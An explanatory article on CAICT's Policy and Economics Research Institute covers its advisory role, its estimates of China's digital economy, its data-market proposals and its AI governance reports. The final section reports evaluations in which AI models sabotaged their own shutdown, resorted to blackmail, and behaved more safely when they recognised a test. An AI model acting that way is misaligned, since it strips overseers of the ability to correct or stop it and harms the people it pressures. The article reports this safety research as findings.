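# The CAICT Policy and Economics Research Institute and its reports on AI governance and the digital economy

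## What is the institute, and how does it advise the Chinese government?

The Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所) is a research unit of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state body in Beijing that belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT regulates telecoms and runs industrial policy for manufacturing, electronics and software. The institute's researchers write about the digital economy, the governance of artificial intelligence, foreign technology law and the international rules for data and digital trade. Some of their work goes to the ministries that commissioned it, and some appears as white papers, blue books and research reports. These publications have no legal force and are not official statements of government policy.

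The institute's English name varies with the translator. "Policy and Economy Institute" and "policy and economy research department" both refer to it, and Chinese newspapers shorten its name to 政经所.

### The academy and its ministry

A member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, traces the academy back to 1957, when it was the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. It became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and passed to the newly created MIIT in 2008. Its English name was the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR). That name was still in use in 2014, when ITU's *YU Xiaohui*, a speaker biography from the United Nations telecoms agency, listed Yu as chief engineer of "CATR of MIIT". By October 2018 the academy was called CAICT. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base*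 (2018), a profile from a project on Chinese technology policy now at Stanford University, gives CATR as its former name and says people in the industry still sometimes used it.

The academy is a research institution directly under MIIT. Chinese law classes it as a public institution (事业单位), which means that the state set it up to do public work, but it is not a government department and cannot issue rules. It also sells services. CAICT's July 2021 guide to its products and services, *产品服务导册*, lists 38 numbered lines of business, from 5G and quantum communication to the prevention of phone fraud, with the digital economy at number 19. The academy offers consulting in most of them, and often testing or certification as well.

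The academy and the ministry are closely linked, and in 2026 the academy's president moved from one to the other. Liu and Dan's *中国信通院院长余晓晖* (2026) reports that Yu Xiaohui was still president on 24 July, when he presented a collection of Asia-Pacific technology projects at a meeting that MIIT hosted in Chengdu. On 20 September the State Council, China's cabinet, made Yu a vice minister of MIIT, according to Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026). China National Radio's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) adds that Yu had been the academy's president and deputy Party secretary. Neither notice names a successor. By late November Yu was speaking for the ministry on telecoms regulation, a subject on which the academy advises it, and was in Hefei setting out the next tasks for the country's telecoms regulators, according to MIIT's *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026).

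### The institute, and how to tell its work from the academy's

The institute still publishes under its own name. In September 2026 it released a report on digital inclusion in the age of AI, which Yicai's *中国信通院政经所发布《数字包容发展研究报告（2026年）》* (2026) reported briefly. The staff member with the best-documented advisory work is Xin Yongfei, a senior engineer who was the institute's vice director in 2017, when ITU published the biography *Xin Yongfei*.

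The CAICT Internet Law Research Center may be mistaken for one of the institute's departments because it works on closely related legal questions. DigiChina listed the centre in 2018 as a subordinate arm of the academy. Porchlight Books' *Caict*, a bookseller's author page that presents the centre alongside Tencent's research institute, also attaches it to CAICT. Neither places it inside the Policy and Economics Research Institute. The overlap in subject makes a link plausible but does not establish one, so the centre's publications are best credited to the academy.

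The same caution applies to reports, because a report's topic is a poor guide to which institute wrote it. The academy's other institutes, including those for artificial intelligence and for cloud computing and big data, publish on subjects that the Policy and Economics Research Institute also covers. The cover is a better guide, but the copyright page can mislead. For example, the cover of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), a study of how governments use large AI models, lists two authors, the Policy and Economics Research Institute and the academy's Industry and Planning Institute. The copyright statement on the next page assigns all rights to the academy and requires anyone who quotes the report to cite the academy as the source, so a journalist who follows it will name neither institute.

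Other covers don't name an institute. The cover of CAICT's *Digital Economy Development in China (2020)* (2020) names only the academy, so a reader can safely credit the report only to the academy unless an author list or a statement from CAICT identifies a more specific author.

| Report | Evidence of authorship | Whom to credit |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Economy Development in China*, July 2020 | Cover: the academy only | The academy |
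| *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, December 2023 | Cover: the Policy and Economics Research Institute and the Industry and Planning Institute | Both institutes, jointly |
| Digital inclusion report, September 2026 | News item on the release: the Policy and Economics Research Institute | The institute |

The joint report's cover does not show which institute wrote which chapter, so a particular argument in it may have come from either.

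### From commissioned study to published rule

Advice often starts when a ministry pays researchers to find out how large an industry is, or what other countries have done about a problem. Xin's biography is the clearest evidence that the institute's own staff do this work, and for more than one ministry. According to ITU, Xin completed many research projects for MIIT and for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency. Xin also helped make policy on Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy of 2015; on Internet Plus, a programme of the same year to spread internet technology through other industries; and on the integration of manufacturing with the internet. The biography omits the studies' titles, so nobody can trace a finding of Xin's from a study to the text of a plan. Speakers also usually supply such biographies themselves. But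 it does link a named member of the institute to named policies, which most descriptions of Chinese think tanks don't do.

A commissioned study can lead to the researchers helping to draft policy, known in Chinese as 支撑起草 ("supporting the drafting"). The ministry decides and signs, while the researchers supply analysis and, at least sometimes, wording. In its 2021 guide, CAICT counted 129 documents for which it had led such support since 2013, or roughly fifteen a year over about eight and a half years. Seventeen were national documents, nine from the State Council and eight from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The other 112 came from ministries, 49 issued jointly by several ministries and 63 by a single one.

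Those figures cover the whole academy, with no breakdown by institute, and the policies mentioned in the guide concern IPv6, cloud computing, big data and the industrial internet as well as AI. The Policy and Economics Research Institute's share could therefore be large or small. The guide also does not define "leading support", and because it is a brochure for customers, the academy has every reason to count generously. The figures do show that Chinese ministries routinely involved the academy in drafting policy in these years. The academy also took part in drafting some documents of the highest rank, including the State Council's development plan for AI.

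According to its guide, the academy's clients besides MIIT include the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology, local governments and the Party's central cyberspace office, which operates publicly as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The National Data Administration is not listed because it opened only in 2023. Xin's projects show that the institute itself worked for the NDRC, but the guide does not specify which of the academy's institutes worked for the CAC.

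Helping to draft a law can lead to a role in enforcing it. DigiChina reports that the academy's experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, China's basic statute on network security, which took effect in 2017. The academy then became one of the outside technical organisations certified to take part in the security reviews of network products that the law requires.

After a rule is issued, CAICT experts explain it to companies, mostly conveying the ministry's views rather than advising the ministry. Chinese laws and regulations tend to be short and general, so companies look to commentary from people close to the drafters for a sense of what the regulator wants. DigiChina says senior CAICT figures regularly speak at industry conferences and write articles and editorials that give MIIT's view of an industry or technology.

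Committee seats let information pass both ways between the academy and the government. Xin sat on an expert advisory group for communications business and management, part of a science and technology committee under MIIT, and on a second advisory group for internet applications. Others at the academy sit on working groups of TC260, the national standards committee for information security. The academy also leads groups of its own. Zhu (2026), in *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声*, describes the launch of one of these, the optical networking group ION-2030, in September 2026. A department of MIIT gave guidance and CAICT led the preparations. The state telecoms operators joined as core members, as did equipment makers such as Huawei and ZTE. The group is meant to do early research, bring the companies to agree on one national technical route, and follow the matching standards work at the ITU. This lets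 the ministry help shape the industry's position and gives the companies a hearing before the standards are fixed. The group is the academy's project, not the institute's, but Xin's seats suggest that the institute's staff work through similar bodies on policy questions.

Public reports are CAICT's most visible way of advising the government and probably its least direct. In the preface to the study of large models in government, dated December 2023 and posted on its website on 4 February 2024, CAICT urges government agencies to prepare for the technology. Unlike a confidential study, such a report is open to anyone, including provincial and city officials who buy AI systems but have no research contract with the academy. But publication is weak evidence of influence, because a recommendation may have reached a ministry months earlier, or no official may ever have asked for it.

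### Whose interests the white papers serve

The academy may also publish white papers to strengthen MIIT's position among government agencies. In its 2018 profile, DigiChina acknowledged that the academy's white papers on big data, blockchain, cybersecurity and AI contain substantial technical detail, but interpreted them as "an effort by MIIT to assert a role within key technology sectors". Several agencies were competing at the time to set technical standards and strategic direction. On this interpretation, a ministry is harder to exclude when the leadership assigns responsibilities if its researchers have already defined the terms and proposed a framework.

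DigiChina offers this as interpretation and cites no internal document for it, but it fits how China divides authority over AI. The CAC leads on online content, algorithms and generative AI services, the NDRC on economic planning, the science ministry on research, and MIIT on industry. A ministry that oversees only part of the field has good reason to publish on the rest. The 2023 study, for example, covers the use of chatbots in city hotlines and government offices, which has little to do with industrial policy. But a think tank with several government clients would publish on such a subject whether or not its parent ministry wanted more authority, so the study does not show whether DigiChina is right.

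The academy does not mention rivalry when it describes itself. Its English profile, published by GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers, calls CAICT "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a platform for innovation and development in industry. The Chinese guide gives it the same two roles. This does not contradict DigiChina, because a body can strengthen its ministry's position by giving honest technical advice.

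In its second role, the academy founded the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and tests AI products. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly news digest from the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security, reports that in April 2026 the academy began assessing "skills", the packaged tools through which AI agents act on other systems, against more than 70 detailed items. In June, according to a later issue, it started to organise an AIIA working group on the sale of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Its partners include Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the state telecoms operators. Because the academy sells assessments and its researchers help to draft rules, it stands to gain when those rules call for assessment. This doesn't prove that any one report is biased, but it is a reason to check the reasoning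 carefully when a CAICT report recommends more testing and certification.

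## How do the reports measure the digital economy, and why do other figures differ?

The headline figure in CAICT's digital economy reports is an estimate of how much of China's GDP comes from digital technology. CAICT has published the reports for eleven years running, and the latest, *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), puts the figure for 2024 at 59.2 trillion yuan, or 43.8% of GDP. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) gives a much smaller official figure for the same year, 14.09 trillion yuan, or 10.5% of GDP. The bureau counts only core digital industries, which supply digital technology or depend on it entirely. CAICT also includes its estimate of what digital technology adds to every other industry, such as farming, steel and retail.

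### The four parts and the headline figure

CAICT divides the digital economy into four parts. Digital industrialisation (数字产业化) is the information and communications sector, which consists of electronics manufacturing, telecoms, software and internet services. Industrial digitalisation (产业数字化) is the extra output and efficiency that other industries gain from digital technology, and CAICT places smart manufacturing, connected vehicles and the platform economy under it. Digital governance covers online public services and the use of technology in administration. Data value (数据价值化) covers turning data into something people can own and sell, from collection and labelling to pricing and trading.

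The headline figure includes only digital industrialisation and industrial digitalisation. In an earlier edition, CAICT (2022) put digital industrialisation at 8.4 trillion yuan and industrial digitalisation at 37.2 trillion for 2021. Apart from rounding, these add up to the reported total of 45.5 trillion, leaving nothing for governance or data. Industrial digitalisation, which nobody can observe directly, made up about 82% of the total.

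The 2026 report also puts the 2024 revenue of China's digital industries at 35.5 trillion yuan. Revenue counts the same chip again each time a firm sells it on, first inside a circuit board and then inside a phone. GDP counts value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for inputs. The 35.5 trillion is therefore not part of the 59.2 trillion.

### How CAICT estimates the gains in other industries

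*A CAICT Approach to Measuring Digital Economy* (Sun, 2018), a set of slides by a senior engineer at the academy, explains CAICT's method. For the information and communications sector, CAICT multiplies each industry's output or income by a value-added rate from the national input-output table, which records what industries buy from one another.

Industrial digitalisation needs a model, because no firm reports how much of its output it owes to its computers. CAICT uses growth accounting, a technique that divides a country's output among the inputs behind it. In simplified form, Sun's model is:

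GDP = F(digital technical progress, ICT capital, other capital, intermediate inputs, human capital, labour)

A residual captures whatever these inputs do not explain. Information and communications technology (ICT) capital is the stock of computers, communications equipment and software that other industries have built up. Industrial digitalisation is the output that the model attributes to this capital, plus the efficiency gain that it attributes to digital technology.

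Most of the work goes into measuring the ICT capital stock:

1. CAICT decides which purchases count as ICT investment. The list includes computers, telecoms equipment and software, and also radar and television equipment.
2. It fills in the years between input-output tables by assuming that investment follows domestic demand, with a correction so that the series meets the next table.
3. It removes price changes with an index that takes the United States as its benchmark.
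4. It adds each year's investment to what remains of the old stock: K(t+1) = I(t) + (1 − d) × K(t), where K is the stock, I is investment and d is the depreciation rate. For computers in China d is 0.3119, so equipment worth 100 yuan counts as about 69 yuan a year later.

Sun leaves the form of F open and names three candidates. The choice affects how much output is attributed to each yuan of ICT capital. Without the final form and its coefficients, an outsider cannot recompute the headline figure from the slides.

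*The Impact of China's Digital Economy Development on Value-Added Tax* (Zou, 2026), a study for the think tank of Peking University HSBC Business School, gives a rival estimate that is easier to follow. The study splits industrial digitalisation into a substitution effect and a synergy effect. The substitution effect is the output that firms get from using ICT capital in place of workers, buildings or other inputs. In farming, for example, ICT capital was worth about 67 billion yuan in 2024 and had grown by 21.1%. Multiplying the two gives 14.1 billion yuan, and a small adjustment for the growth of farming itself reduces this to 13.6 billion. Zou adds this to a running total that starts in 2003, raising it from 143.2 billion to 156.8 billion.

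The synergy effect is a share of the growth in total factor productivity, meaning the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. Zou attributes 17% of that growth to ICT, a share taken from earlier work by the economists Cai Yuezhou and Niu Xinxing. Doubling the share to 34% would double the synergy effect and add 8.6 trillion yuan to Zou's total for 2024. The running totals also affect the result, because a gain added in 2005 is still counted twenty years later.

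### Where the gap comes from

CAICT's total for 2024 is 45.1 trillion yuan higher than the bureau's. If digital industrialisation made up the same share of CAICT's total in 2024 as in 2021, it came to about 10.9 trillion yuan, and industrial digitalisation to about 48.3 trillion.

| Estimate for 2024, trillion yuan | Digital industries | Gains in other industries | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
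| National Bureau of Statistics | 14.1 | not counted | 14.1 | 10.5% |
| Zou | 14.6 | 16.9 | 31.5 | 23.4% |
| CAICT (split estimated from 2021 shares) | about 10.9 | about 48.3 | 59.2 | 43.8% |

On this estimate, CAICT counts less than the bureau for the digital industries themselves, so industrial digitalisation accounts for slightly more than the whole gap. The bureau's list of 126 industry subcategories includes activities that rely entirely on digital technology or data.

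The difference in scope explains only part of the gap between CAICT's figure and the bureau's. Zou uses the same broad scope as CAICT but arrives at roughly half the total. By Zou's numbers, moving from the bureau's scope to the broad one adds about 17 trillion yuan. The other 28 trillion or so, around three-fifths of the gap, comes from CAICT's much higher estimate for the same scope. Zou's figure for 2025 is 34.4 trillion yuan, or 24.5% of GDP, still far below CAICT's for 2024.

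A test in Chongqing also gave a smaller result than CAICT's. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *数字经济全口径增加值核算方法研究*, used input-output tables, census records and a special survey of 420 companies instead of growth accounting. They assumed that if digital products make up a tenth of what an industry buys, digital technology accounts for a tenth of its value added. For 2018 to 2021, they found that the value added by digital technology in other industries was only slightly larger than that of the core digital industries. Zou's ratio of the two for 2024 is about 1.2 to 1, and CAICT's for 2021 was 4.4 to 1. Chongqing is a single city with its own mix of industries, so its ratio may not hold for the country, but CAICT's estimate looks like the outlier.

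### The case for a broad measure, and the objections

A narrow count misses much of what digital investment is meant to achieve. Ren and colleagues describe a lift factory that installed a digital production line and built more lifts. Official statistics cannot separate the value of the digital equipment from that of the lifts. A ministry that wants factories to digitalise can learn little about its success from the size of the software industry. The bureau accepts the idea of a broader count in principle, since its 2021 classification includes a category for industries that digital technology makes more efficient, but the 10.5% figure excludes it.

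One objection is that the broad figure is not a share of GDP in the same sense as manufacturing's share, because it overlaps with other sectors. The lifts already count as manufacturing, and CAICT counts part of their value again as digital. This is legitimate within CAICT's framework, but a reader who adds the 43.8% to the shares of all the conventional sectors, such as farming and construction, will get a total above 100%.

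A more serious objection is that the estimate depends on a comparison with a hypothetical economy in which the same firms had no digital technology. Ren and colleagues credit CAICT with being the first to apply growth accounting to industrial digitalisation, but they judge such models poorly suited to government statistics and note that results vary widely between studies. The same problem affects the growth rate. CAICT reports that the digital economy grew by 9.69% in nominal terms in 2024, 5.5 percentage points faster than GDP, and treats this as a sign of resilience. The revenue of the digital industries grew by only 5.5%, so much of the faster growth probably came from the modelled part of the estimate.

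UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, finds no universally agreed definition of the digital economy and uses core, narrow and broad scopes side by side. Figures from Chinese governments also differ. The National Data Administration's report for 2025 put the digital economy's core industries at more than 10.5% of national GDP, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026). For the same year, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks Second Globally in 2025 Digital Economy Benchmark City Evaluation* (2026) put the capital's digital economy at 46.4% of city GDP. A city with many software companies would have a high share under any definition, but the two percentages are comparable only if they cover the same industries.

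In the preface to its 2026 report, CAICT describes its estimates as purely academic research, for study and reference only, and says they do not represent official government data. News stories that call its 59.2 trillion yuan estimate an official Chinese figure are wrong by CAICT's own account.

### Does digital investment raise profit?

The 2026 report also claims that digital investment makes companies more profitable. CAICT sorts 42 sectors into three groups by how much of their input is digital and compares the groups' results for 2023. The cost of sales falls as digital input rises, from 81.64% of revenue in the least digital group to 77.57% in the middle group and 71.97% in the most digital. Profit as a share of costs is highest in the most digital group, at 18.27%, but it is lower in the middle group (7.30%) than in the least digital (9.14%).

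CAICT attributes the exception to primary products such as coal, metal ores and oil, whose prices depend on world markets and geopolitics. Without those industries, the middle group earns 5.62% and the least digital group 4.67%, which is the expected order. The explanation is reasonable, but other industries also earn profits for reasons unrelated to digitalisation, and CAICT leaves them in. The most digital group includes finance, where profits depend heavily on interest margins and licensing rules, and public administration, which does not operate for profit. A fair test would remove such cases from every group.

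Even a perfect ordering would show only a correlation between digital spending and profit. Profitable industries can afford more technology, so higher profit may lead to more digital spending, and a third factor such as weak competition could raise both. CAICT also cites a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity changes with another, but does not list which other factors it held constant. A study comparing similar firms in one industry before and after some of them invested would give better evidence, ideally where a subsidy or a local programme determined which firms invested first.

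The size of the claimed effect is also hard to believe. CAICT states that each 1% rise in digital input lowers the ratio of costs to revenue by 9.17%. In the real economy, a 1% rise would therefore cut the ratio from its 2023 level of 84.23% to about 76.5%. Yet CAICT forecasts that digital capital per worker will grow by 11.53% a year while the ratio falls only to 83.24% by 2027. Digital input and digital capital per worker are different measures, and "1%" may mean one percentage point of an industry's inputs, but the 9.17% figure is still not a sound basis for a company's budget.

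Some of CAICT's more detailed findings give its thesis less support. It estimates that a 1% rise in digital input cut production costs by 2.33% before 2020 but by only 1.53% from 2021, because firms had already made the easy savings and now spend more on software, data and training. Savings on sales costs are small, at 0.44%, partly because better information increases competition and makes marketing more expensive. Zou also finds that since 2020 the synergy effect has fallen or stagnated relative to output in 11 of 17 industries, while the substitution effect has grown in 16. This suggests that firms are replacing other inputs with technology faster than they are becoming more productive.

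CAICT's claim that digital productivity stabilises the economy is weaker still. Its evidence is that, from 2013 to 2024, digital productivity's contribution to growth had a standard deviation of 2.35%, compared with 2.82% for nominal GDP growth. The contribution varied slightly less, but this doesn't show that it made GDP growth steadier.

### Comparing countries

The academy uses the same approach for other countries in a companion series on the global digital economy. In the four-country comparison that Sun presented in 2018, the United States led, with a digital economy worth as much as 44.7% of GDP. China's digital economy was larger than Japan's or Britain's in absolute terms, but made up a much smaller share of GDP than in the other three countries.

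Such rankings depend on choices that have little to do with how digital a country is. Sun takes depreciation rates from different sources for different countries. The annual rate for communications equipment is 26.44% in China, 31.87% in Japan and 11.5% in Britain. At these rates, equipment that cost 100 counts as about 40 in China and 69 in Britain after three years. Part of the gap may exist because Chinese operators replace their networks sooner, but part may come from how each source measures depreciation.

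The price index is also weak because it relies on American data. If ICT prices fell more slowly in China than in the United States, relative to other prices, the method would overstate China's real investment. Sun also reports that a 10% rise in mobile broadband penetration lifts total factor productivity in China by 4.0%, well above the world average. The coefficient behind this figure comes from a trend across countries at different income levels, so it estimates the gain expected in a country as rich as China. A country's total in dollars also changes with the exchange rate. The rankings are more reliable as a rough guide to which economies are large than as evidence that one has overtaken another by a few points.

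### Who owns data, and what it is worth

Chinese policy treats data as a factor of production, an economic input like land, labour and capital, and CAICT supports this. Its most detailed work on the subject comes from a sister institute for cloud computing and big data, and the 2026 report's cover names no institute, so the arguments below are attributed to CAICT as a whole.

CAICT wants a single national system in which a company registers its rights to data once and every province recognises them. It also wants rules that excuse honest mistakes, so that firms are not afraid to share data. The sister institute is more cautious. China's policy separates the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to sell products made from it, without settling who owns the data outright. According to CAICT's *数据要素发展报告(2025 年)* (2025), nobody has yet turned this separation into standards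 that a company can apply directly. A register could still help in a dispute by recording who claims what, but it cannot settle a conflict between a carmaker and a driver over the same journey records until the law defines their rights.

Pricing is more developed for public data, which governments license to operators. The same report supports limits on both an operator's total revenue and its fees, to prevent monopoly profits. The pricing rules also provide a procedure for officials who did not know how to set a price or were afraid to. Fujian province charges separately for technical services and for storage and computing, and waives the technical fee for public-interest uses. In June 2025 the province delivered the first product under government-guided prices, in a contract worth more than a million yuan.

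Companies trade most other data privately. Official estimates cited in the report put the national market at more than 160 billion yuan in 2024, of which exchanges handled only about 30 billion, including deals that the parties merely registered there. CAICT says buyers negotiate directly with sellers because they need different formats, encryption and delivery. It therefore sees a future for the exchanges in checking compliance and serving particular industries. It also wants companies to disclose more. One satellite-data firm showed zero data resources in its accounts while it offered products on five exchanges.

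### Platform competition

One company can also come to control a private data market. The sister institute gives the example of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. In December 2022 China's market regulator found that CNKI had held and abused a dominant position since 2014. CAICT's most concrete discussion of competition in either report therefore concerns a specialised publisher rather than a large consumer platform.

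In one sentence of the 2026 report, CAICT recommends that the state support platform companies in innovation, job creation and international competition. The wording closely follows a formula that China's leaders have used since December 2022, when they moved away from the antitrust campaign of 2020 and 2021. CAICT is not calling for deregulation, since elsewhere in the report it lists platform regulation among the areas where rules are advancing and describes routine supervision with targeted campaigns. But it does not discuss how to define a platform's market or when a merger should concern the regulator. The recommendation is better evidence of current government policy than of what CAICT's economists have found.

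## What do the AI governance reports argue, and did they shape China's AI rules?

It is easier to tell whether CAICT's reports lead or follow government policy on artificial intelligence than on platforms, because both the reports and the rules have clear dates. China's main rules for chatbots and image generators, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. The institute's fullest account of how to govern such systems came out three months later, so it cannot have caused the rules, but it explains how the institute understands them.

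### Who wrote which report

CAICT published an AI Governance White Paper in 2020, and different parts of the academy have since added to the series. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) discussed governance alongside innovation and engineering, and treated it mainly as a matter of making systems trustworthy and safe. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) has the strongest link to the institute, because its cover names the institute and a laboratory for algorithm security at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

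| Report | Whom to credit |
|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence White Paper*, April 2022 | The academy |
| Large-model governance report, November 2023 | The institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory |
| Study of large models in government, December 2023 | The institute and the Industry and Planning Institute |
| AI risk governance report, December 2024 | The academy's AI research institute |
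| AI Governance Blue Book, December 2024 | The academy |
| AI safety governance report, January 2026 | The academy |

CAICT's risk governance report and the Blue Book, both from December 2024, are easy to confuse. The risk governance report's cover credits the academy's AI research institute. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* lists MIIT as the Blue Book's author and CAICT as its publisher, which makes a think tank's work look like a ministry's.

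The January 2026 report builds on both. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, covered a slide version in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. According to the newsletter, the four authors have ties to CAICT, its industry alliance the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. If people from two ministries helped write it, the report is probably closer to official thinking than most CAICT papers.

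### Why approval before release is not enough

Regulators often check a product once, before it goes on sale. In the 2023 report, CAICT gives three reasons why this fails for large models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The models change in ways people struggle to control, new versions arrive faster than regulators can follow, and the models are so opaque that it is hard to establish who is at fault when one causes harm.

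The claim about evolution is the least well supported. A released model normally changes only when its developer updates it. CAICT instead gives a detailed account of emergence, in which large models show abilities that smaller ones lack and that nobody trained for. Researchers cannot predict the size at which this will happen, which is a good reason to test a model repeatedly but not evidence that models change on their own. CAICT's example is a chatbot that threatened to publish a user's personal details after the user provoked it, which is bad behaviour but does not show an ability that appeared at a certain size.

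CAICT's alternative is agile governance (敏捷治理), a term it traces to the World Economic Forum in 2018. Under this approach, regulators set general principles, watch how people use the technology and revise the detailed rules as they learn. They also keep in close contact with developers and users, who often see problems first. Drawing on a 2019 article by the policy scholar Xue Lan, CAICT recommends that regulators act early but leniently. If they act early, companies waste less money on products that the rules later forbid. Leniency means letting companies correct low-risk faults themselves.

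Under this approach, binding law sets the minimum requirements, while ethical norms, technical standards and codes of conduct supply the detail. For example, Chinese regulations require providers to label AI-generated content, and a separate guide specifies the position, size and content of the label for text, images, audio and video. Officials can revise the guide without amending the regulations. CAICT also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies would test products under supervision and relaxed rules, starting in media, education and health care. Officials would use the results to keep an up-to-date list of AI uses sorted by risk.

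### Data, copyright, values and content

The 2023 report covers four disputed subjects and gives the most space to training data. CAICT considers good Chinese text especially scarce, and notes that only 1.27% of the raw text collected for OpenAI's GPT-3 remained after quality filtering. It wants companies and governments to share more data, and expects part of the shortage to be met with synthetic data, which computers generate to imitate real records.

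At the same time, CAICT wants strict consent for personal information. A company that trains a model on faces or voiceprints should ask each person separately. These aims conflict, most obviously over the right to deletion. Deleting a record from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and removing that takes the developer time and money. CAICT relays a European proposal to anonymise records and collect fewer of them, which helps with future models but not existing ones.

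CAICT sides with developers on copyright. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and mass machine learning is not among them, so a developer who trains on protected works without a licence risks a lawsuit. CAICT wants lawmakers to add an exception for text and data mining, and does not propose paying authors in return. It argues that developers may move abroad without an exception, that small datasets produce biased models, and that licence fees favour the richest companies.

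Chinese courts have also disagreed about who owns a model's output. In a case against Baidu, a Beijing court held that only a natural person can be an author. A Shenzhen court protected a text that Tencent had produced with AI, because the staff's choices had shaped it. CAICT asks lawmakers to settle the question and raises the possibility of a shorter term of protection, because machines produce works quickly.

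The third subject is value alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match human values and intentions. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers use the rankings to train it further. CAICT points out that this is expensive for more complex models, that the rankings reflect the trainers' own values, and that nobody knows how to keep a system aligned over the long term. Its examples of alignment work include a dataset from the broadcaster Phoenix TV, meant to align AI with Chinese culture. So CAICT uses the term for both keeping a model under human control and fitting its answers to a national culture, without separating the two, although a model could achieve one without the other.

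For content safety, CAICT relies mostly on disclosure. It describes how the question-and-answer site Zhihu limits the reach of AI-assisted posts that their authors have not labelled. It also favours heavier duties for large platforms, where false content can reach more people.

### Filing, testing and tracing

China already had three tools for putting these ideas into practice, though CAICT acknowledges that testing and tracing have limits. The first tool is algorithm filing (算法备案). Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a provider must file if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. It submits a safety self-assessment and describes the algorithm's data, model, risks and safeguards. After a review, the regulator issues a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. According to CAICT, the CAC had issued 151 numbers by November 2023, 100 of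 them for generative AI. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87% of those 100.

The same article requires a security assessment. This requirement dates back to 2017 and 2018 rules for online news and information services, and it still focuses mainly on content safety. In 2023, China had a national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, but none specifically for large models. Most available tests used exam questions to measure models' abilities rather than their safety. CAICT complains that some developers game the rankings. One model came tenth in a Chinese ranking and near the top of a consultancy's ranking.

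Investigators can trace AI-generated content after publication by looking for a watermark the developer hid in it, or by running a detector that looks for statistical signs of machine writing. Watermarks work better for images and video than for text, and companies had not agreed on a common format. Detectors were unreliable, and OpenAI's caught only 26% of AI-written text. CAICT speaks well of another detector, LLMDet. It comes from the same institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the report's co-author, so an independent test would be better evidence.

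Of the three problems, these tools help most with rapid change, because providers must file changes to their algorithms and officials can revise standards between laws. But filing is itself a check before release, and CAICT does not specify how much a model must change before the provider has to file again. The remedy for unpredictable abilities depends on tests that CAICT considered immature.

The tools are least useful for establishing fault. A watermark may reveal which model produced a fake video, but CAICT concedes that existing marks identify the user, not the provider. Even a perfect watermark would not settle whether the developer, the company that built the app or the user should pay for the harm. CAICT proposes reducing or waiving liability for companies with good compliance systems, which would encourage caution but would not resolve the victim's claim.

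### Large models in government offices

The December 2023 study shows that officials adopted the technology before such questions were answered. CAICT counts at least 56 suppliers with large-model products for government, 15 of which had registered their models. Its table lists 29 suppliers under government services, 20 under urban management and only four under public security. The table records companies and intended uses, so it does not prove that 56 systems were in daily use.

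CAICT's argument for adoption is about workload. Calls to Beijing's 12345 hotline rose from 11.04 million in 2020 to 75.92 million in 2022, and 88% of the calls in 2022 were simple enquiries. The study describes four projects:

- In Guangdong, China Telecom's model answers questions on the province's service platform, with a reported accuracy above 90%.
- In Heilongjiang, China Mobile's model had handled 107,100 question-and-answer sessions, with reported satisfaction of 98.7%.
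- In Shenzhen's Futian district, Huawei trained an assistant on more than 200,000 items, including hotline records and policy documents.
- In Shanghai's Tangqiao subdistrict, a system from the speech-technology company iFlytek assigns local incidents to departments, and reportedly made this more than 30% more efficient.

CAICT does not explain how these results were measured or compare them with results from similar offices that lacked the technology. It recommends starting with low-risk work, such as drafting emails and searching for information, and leaving policy questions from the public until later, but several of the four systems already answered such questions.

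The study reached English readers through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In its introduction, CSET accepts that the systems could improve public services. But it notes that many local governments focus on detecting and suppressing social disturbances early, and infers that they are using the models to "enhance and intensify China's surveillance state". Some details in the study support this concern. Guangdong's system searches hotline records for "hot-button events", Tangqiao's looks for hidden dangers, and Huawei worked with Xi'an to add a vision model to the city's cameras.

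None of this shows how often officials use the systems against protesters or critics. The same software could detect a broken water main or a planned demonstration from a cluster of complaints. The rules limiting its use therefore matter, and CAICT identifies a serious gap in them. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a government's internal decisions. Laws on data security and personal information do apply, but CAICT found no detailed requirements for government AI on transparency, responsibility or bias.

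### New risks, and a larger role for companies

In its 2023 report, CAICT worried about false answers, leaked secrets, deepfakes, lost jobs and dependence on chatbots. Its January 2026 report keeps most of these concerns and adds risks from more capable systems. AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software, can give an attacker access to everything they control. CAICT also cites tests in which models resisted control. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of one scenario. Other researchers found that some models behaved more safely when they recognised a test. The shutdown and blackmail figures come from staged situations, so they indicate what the models can do but don't measure how often they do it in ordinary use.

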